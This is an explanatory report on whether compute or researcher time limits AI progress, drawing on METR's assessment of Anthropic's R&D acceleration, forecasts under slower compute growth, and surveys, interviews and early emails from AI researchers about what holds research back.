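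If the automated tasks had previously taken 26% of the time and AI reduced that to nothing, the whole research process would run about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), rather than 1.26 times. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the results, or larger if AI also helped with the remaining tasks.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two but described a factor above two as plausible.

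METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising 1.9 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

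The result depends on which models are counted. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on models that the public can't test.

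Epoch AI's public scores suggest that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with competitors, as Naam argues. Anthropic's models improved by about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, then by 23 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four points below the industry trend, while Claude Fable 5 was slightly above it. Ending the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which came out in July and scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5, reduces the later rate to 17.5 points a year.

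### AI assistance or more R&D compute

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger effect on their own work, saying AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

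METR's statement concerns training compute, which leaves open the effect of experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute as well. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

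Suppose AI assistance doubles a company's research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, making progress twice as fast. AI assistance alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, which is 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for the growth of R&D compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. Its spending on R&D compute grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. By Tadepalli's formula, five times as much compute would by itself make progress about 2.1 times as fast. The true effect must have been smaller, because GPU prices rose, some of the extra compute only made up for ideas getting harder to find, and some went to training runs. Naam cites a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster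 growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

This is some of the best available evidence that experiment compute speeds up research, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

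### OpenAI's measures and Naam's reading of them

OpenAI has published more detail about how its agents do on real research tasks. Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks that take about nine minutes. The task lengths predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

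Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by timing generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as someone who already knows the work. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while a researcher may give an agent an unclear request or broken tools. Naam raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for such problems, so the 16 minutes is partly his own estimate.

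He also found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. That period is short, and researchers may give better agents harder tasks. Still, a rise in scores of 14 points a year does not necessarily mean that research inside the company is speeding up at a similar rate.

In an earlier article, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He is much more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures put AI's contribution at a little over half the necessary strength.

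OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It has also published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same (Zvi's *AI #196* describes the proposal). This would make pre-training easier to compare between companies, though perplexity would not reflect most of the gains from reasoning training.

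All these measures come from the companies' own records, and the companies decide what to release. Both are raising money, which gives them a reason to appear to be making fast progress. Anthropic also has a reason to report less than a doubling, because it has promised additional safety measures once AI makes its research twice as fast.

### Forecasts if compute grows more slowly

Forecasters have also used the relationship between compute and past progress to estimate what a slowdown would do. The most explicit attempt is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts with the research function from the economic models, but leaves out thinking work, so only experiment compute K improves the algorithms A:

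dA/dt = θ × A^φ × K^λ

They then assume that the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms:

H = constant × (A × C)^γ

If φ is below 1, algorithms eventually improve at a percentage rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute both grow at the rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

γ × (1 + λ/(1 − φ)) × g

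More compute therefore helps in two ways, through larger training runs and better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/(1 − φ) at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same, and ten times as much of both kinds of compute eventually makes it 7.7 times as long.

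In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Suppose the horizon is two hours and doubles every seven months. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, takes 6.4 doublings, or 45 months. If the growth of compute halves after two years, the last three doublings take 14 months each, and the horizon reaches a working month after about 65 months instead. Every later doubling adds another seven months to the delay, so more ambitious milestones are delayed longer.

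Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown would delay an AI system that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

They tested the assumed link between training compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly the same. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced size and data. The time horizon seemed to level off slightly in the largest models, and allowing for this increased the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model had a smaller effect, with halved compute growth then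 reducing growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The IEA's electricity projections implied that compute might grow 16-fold over five years, or about 1.74 times a year, compared with 2.6 times a year recently. If R&D compute slowed in the same proportion, the time horizon would grow at 58% of its former rate, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers. If AI assistance explains even half of Anthropic's acceleration, thinking work also contributes to progress, and cheaper AI labour could offset some of a slowdown in compute.

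Recent time horizons have also grown faster than the model's starting trend. Bengio and colleagues put the best time horizon at just over two hours in August 2025. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 16 hours in about May 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in early 2026.

METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), explains why such changes in the rate matter so much. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, it would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach a horizon of one month. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be only seven months later, but if each doubling took 50% longer, it would be 2.4 years later.

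The paper predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial amount of research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed the trend up again. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though METR said it was not confident about this. OpenAI's projections put the slowdown in compute later, around 2028.

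## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say holds them back

The people working on a research project usually know whether they are waiting for GPUs, data or colleagues, which company-wide figures can't show. Their answers in surveys and interviews depend heavily on how much compute they already use.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, most AI researchers in the United States seem to have needed people more than GPUs. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) describes a survey run at CSET that year. The team compiled a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in journals, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If they wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

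Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

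Fifty-nine percent of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven the previous decade's progress, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the figures were 31% for the previous decade and 53% for the next.

The heaviest users of compute were much more worried about running short of it, especially those at universities. But there were so few of them that Gelles and colleagues had to group together everyone whose largest project had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours. So although the survey is good evidence about AI research in general, it is weak evidence about the few companies that buy most of the GPUs.

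### If a company had unlimited researchers

People who have worked at those companies put more emphasis on compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company could then do 900 times as much thinking. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, with enough extra compute to run the copies.

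Most of the five said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously. The interviewers then went through a list of ways to get more out of the same compute. The table shows each researcher's estimates. The overall pace is calculated from how long they thought a given number of years' progress would take. The last three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

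| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
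| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

Even the most optimistic researcher expected 900 times as much thinking work to make progress only 20 times as fast. But the individual estimates aren't very consistent. The three savings multiply to 40 even using the lowest figures from the third researcher, who also expected better allocation of GPUs and staff to make the whole project at least ten times as fast. The savings probably overlap, since shortening an experiment saves no compute if better planning has already made it unnecessary.

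The researchers agreed more about small experiments than about large ones. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so a company with unlimited programmers could run many more of them. It would still have to wait for the results of large experiments, which lose little time to bugs because engineers usually find the bugs in smaller runs first. How much the extra small experiments would help depends on whether they can replace large ones. One interviewee said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

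They also disagreed about how much better researchers could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many are already good at it and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could save a great deal of compute. Search theory also leaves open how much more the best experiments are worth than the rest.

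Some work would avoid the compute limit. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, uses little compute and depends more on talent. Another pointed out that robotics needs data from the physical world, which neither GPUs nor faster thinking can provide quickly.

The scenario makes compute the obvious answer, because a company with 900 times as much thinking work and no more compute than it would otherwise have had faces few other limits. The interviews are therefore better evidence about a future with abundant AI researchers than about what slowed companies down in 2024.

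### Newer interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. These counts are only a rough guide, because the interviewers asked what might stop AI from automating research, not what slowed the researchers' own work. Someone who didn't mention compute may still have thought it important.

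Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficult part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. A researcher at a leading company said that human time was currently a key constraint on progress, and that this constraint would disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough.

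A professor among the participants described automated research as "essentially a humongous search" through the settings that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to it given enough compute and effort. A more doubtful PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few extremely valuable ones. Field and colleagues report this as a reason to doubt that AI will soon do research by itself, but it is also a reason to test more ideas.

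### One large experiment or many small ones

In an email to Elon Musk and others on 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that large clusters help mainly because "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He wrote that running many experiments was much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email on 13 December 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

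Sutskever explained that researchers had only recently learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of GPUs. Before that, a large cluster could run more experiments but couldn't finish a large one any sooner, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. By 2017, a large cluster could run an experiment 100 times as big in about the same time. He estimated that a laboratory therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

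In another email a month later, he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the details in their heads, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The size of the cluster then determines the size of the experiments. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would increase the computing available in ten days from 144,000 GPU-hours to 1.2 million.

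If he was right, a company would gain little by filling a large cluster with five-minute trials like those of autoresearch. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, each taking 10,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory with 100 GPUs would finish in 83 days. With 1,000 GPUs, it could run ten projects side by side and finish them all in 83 days. It could also give all its GPUs to one project at a time and finish each in about eight days, if engineers could split the work across the chips without losses. The ten projects would still take 83 days in total, but researchers could use what they learned from each one to plan the next.

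The 95% is Sutskever's impression, not a measurement. One of OpenAI's main projects at the time was a program that played the video game Dota 2, and the program played better when a single experiment used more compute. So some of what Sutskever called progress probably came from more compute rather than better methods.

His emphasis also varied. In February 2016 he wrote that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". In the July 2017 email that asked for 5,000 GPUs, he also wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He seems to have thought OpenAI was short of both people and GPUs, which is plausible for a laboratory with 55 staff and 600 GPUs.

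### Ten times the compute, or a tenth of it

Cunningham and colleagues suggested asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the compute. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used two informal polls that asked researchers a similar question. They needed the answers for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

| Respondents | Change in compute | Median estimate of research speed |
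|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | ten times as much | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the high end |
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | ten times as much | 1.18 times |
| the same 6 researchers | a tenth as much | 0.6 times |

The six researchers expected to lose 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute but to gain only 18% with ten times as much. If each tenfold change had the same proportional effect, the gain would have been 67%. The expected gain was presumably smaller because they had chosen projects that suited the compute they had.

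Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% to get a figure for the leading companies, where research depends more on compute. One of their tables lists the 40% as a survey result, but it is their own guess, so economists who use it to calculate the weight of compute are relying on that guess.

The difference between 40% and 60% has a large effect on the forecast. If every researcher in a company thought 30 times as fast, the company would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland extend their 40% to this case and estimate that each hour would produce 22% as much progress, so the company would progress about seven times as fast as before (30 × 0.22). With the six researchers' median of 60%, it would progress about 14 times as fast.

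The same forecast includes a small survey, but it concerns talent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everybody were as good as its best researcher rather than its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

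Real companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising everyone to the level of the best would make today's research about 2.5 times as fast. Their guess of 40% implies the same gain from ten times the compute, if the effect is the same in both directions. Both numbers are guesses, but they help explain why companies compete so hard for a few researchers and also spend billions of dollars on chips.

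There are few newer figures on how much faster researchers would work with more compute. Field and colleagues don't report one for their participants. Anthropic's staff have estimated how much AI helps them, but that doesn't measure the effect of more compute.

### Why a shortage of GPUs can be misleading

Researchers adapt to the compute they have, so a survey of their present work can miss the effects of a shortage. One respondent to the survey by Gelles and colleagues would have liked more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this may never abandon a project for lack of GPUs, even if more GPUs would have led them to a more valuable one. By contrast, people who choose to work on very large models will always feel short of compute, because they can nearly always make the next model larger.

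A queue for GPUs can also make the need for them look greater than it is. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs to explore questions. Under such a system, researchers have little reason to consider what an experiment costs the company. If a run uses $2,000 of compute and its result is worth $500, a researcher with unused quota will still submit it. The backlog that one of Forethought's interviewees described therefore shows that researchers wanted more GPU-hours, but not that the extra experiments would have been worth the money.

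Some researchers also stand to gain from their answers. In his June email to one of OpenAI's two chairmen, Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. University researchers may hope that a survey will persuade the government to provide compute. Anonymous interviews reduce this problem, but the results still depend on who agrees to take part. Forethought found its five interviewees through existing contacts and says they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Participants told them that people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to join the leading companies, and that universities reward scepticism.

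Few researchers can judge how compute affects their whole company. A researcher who gets ten times as many GPUs from a shared pool will work faster, but somebody else's project may slow down. If the whole company gets ten times as many, everybody can run larger experiments, but managers may use most of the new chips for a bigger final training run.
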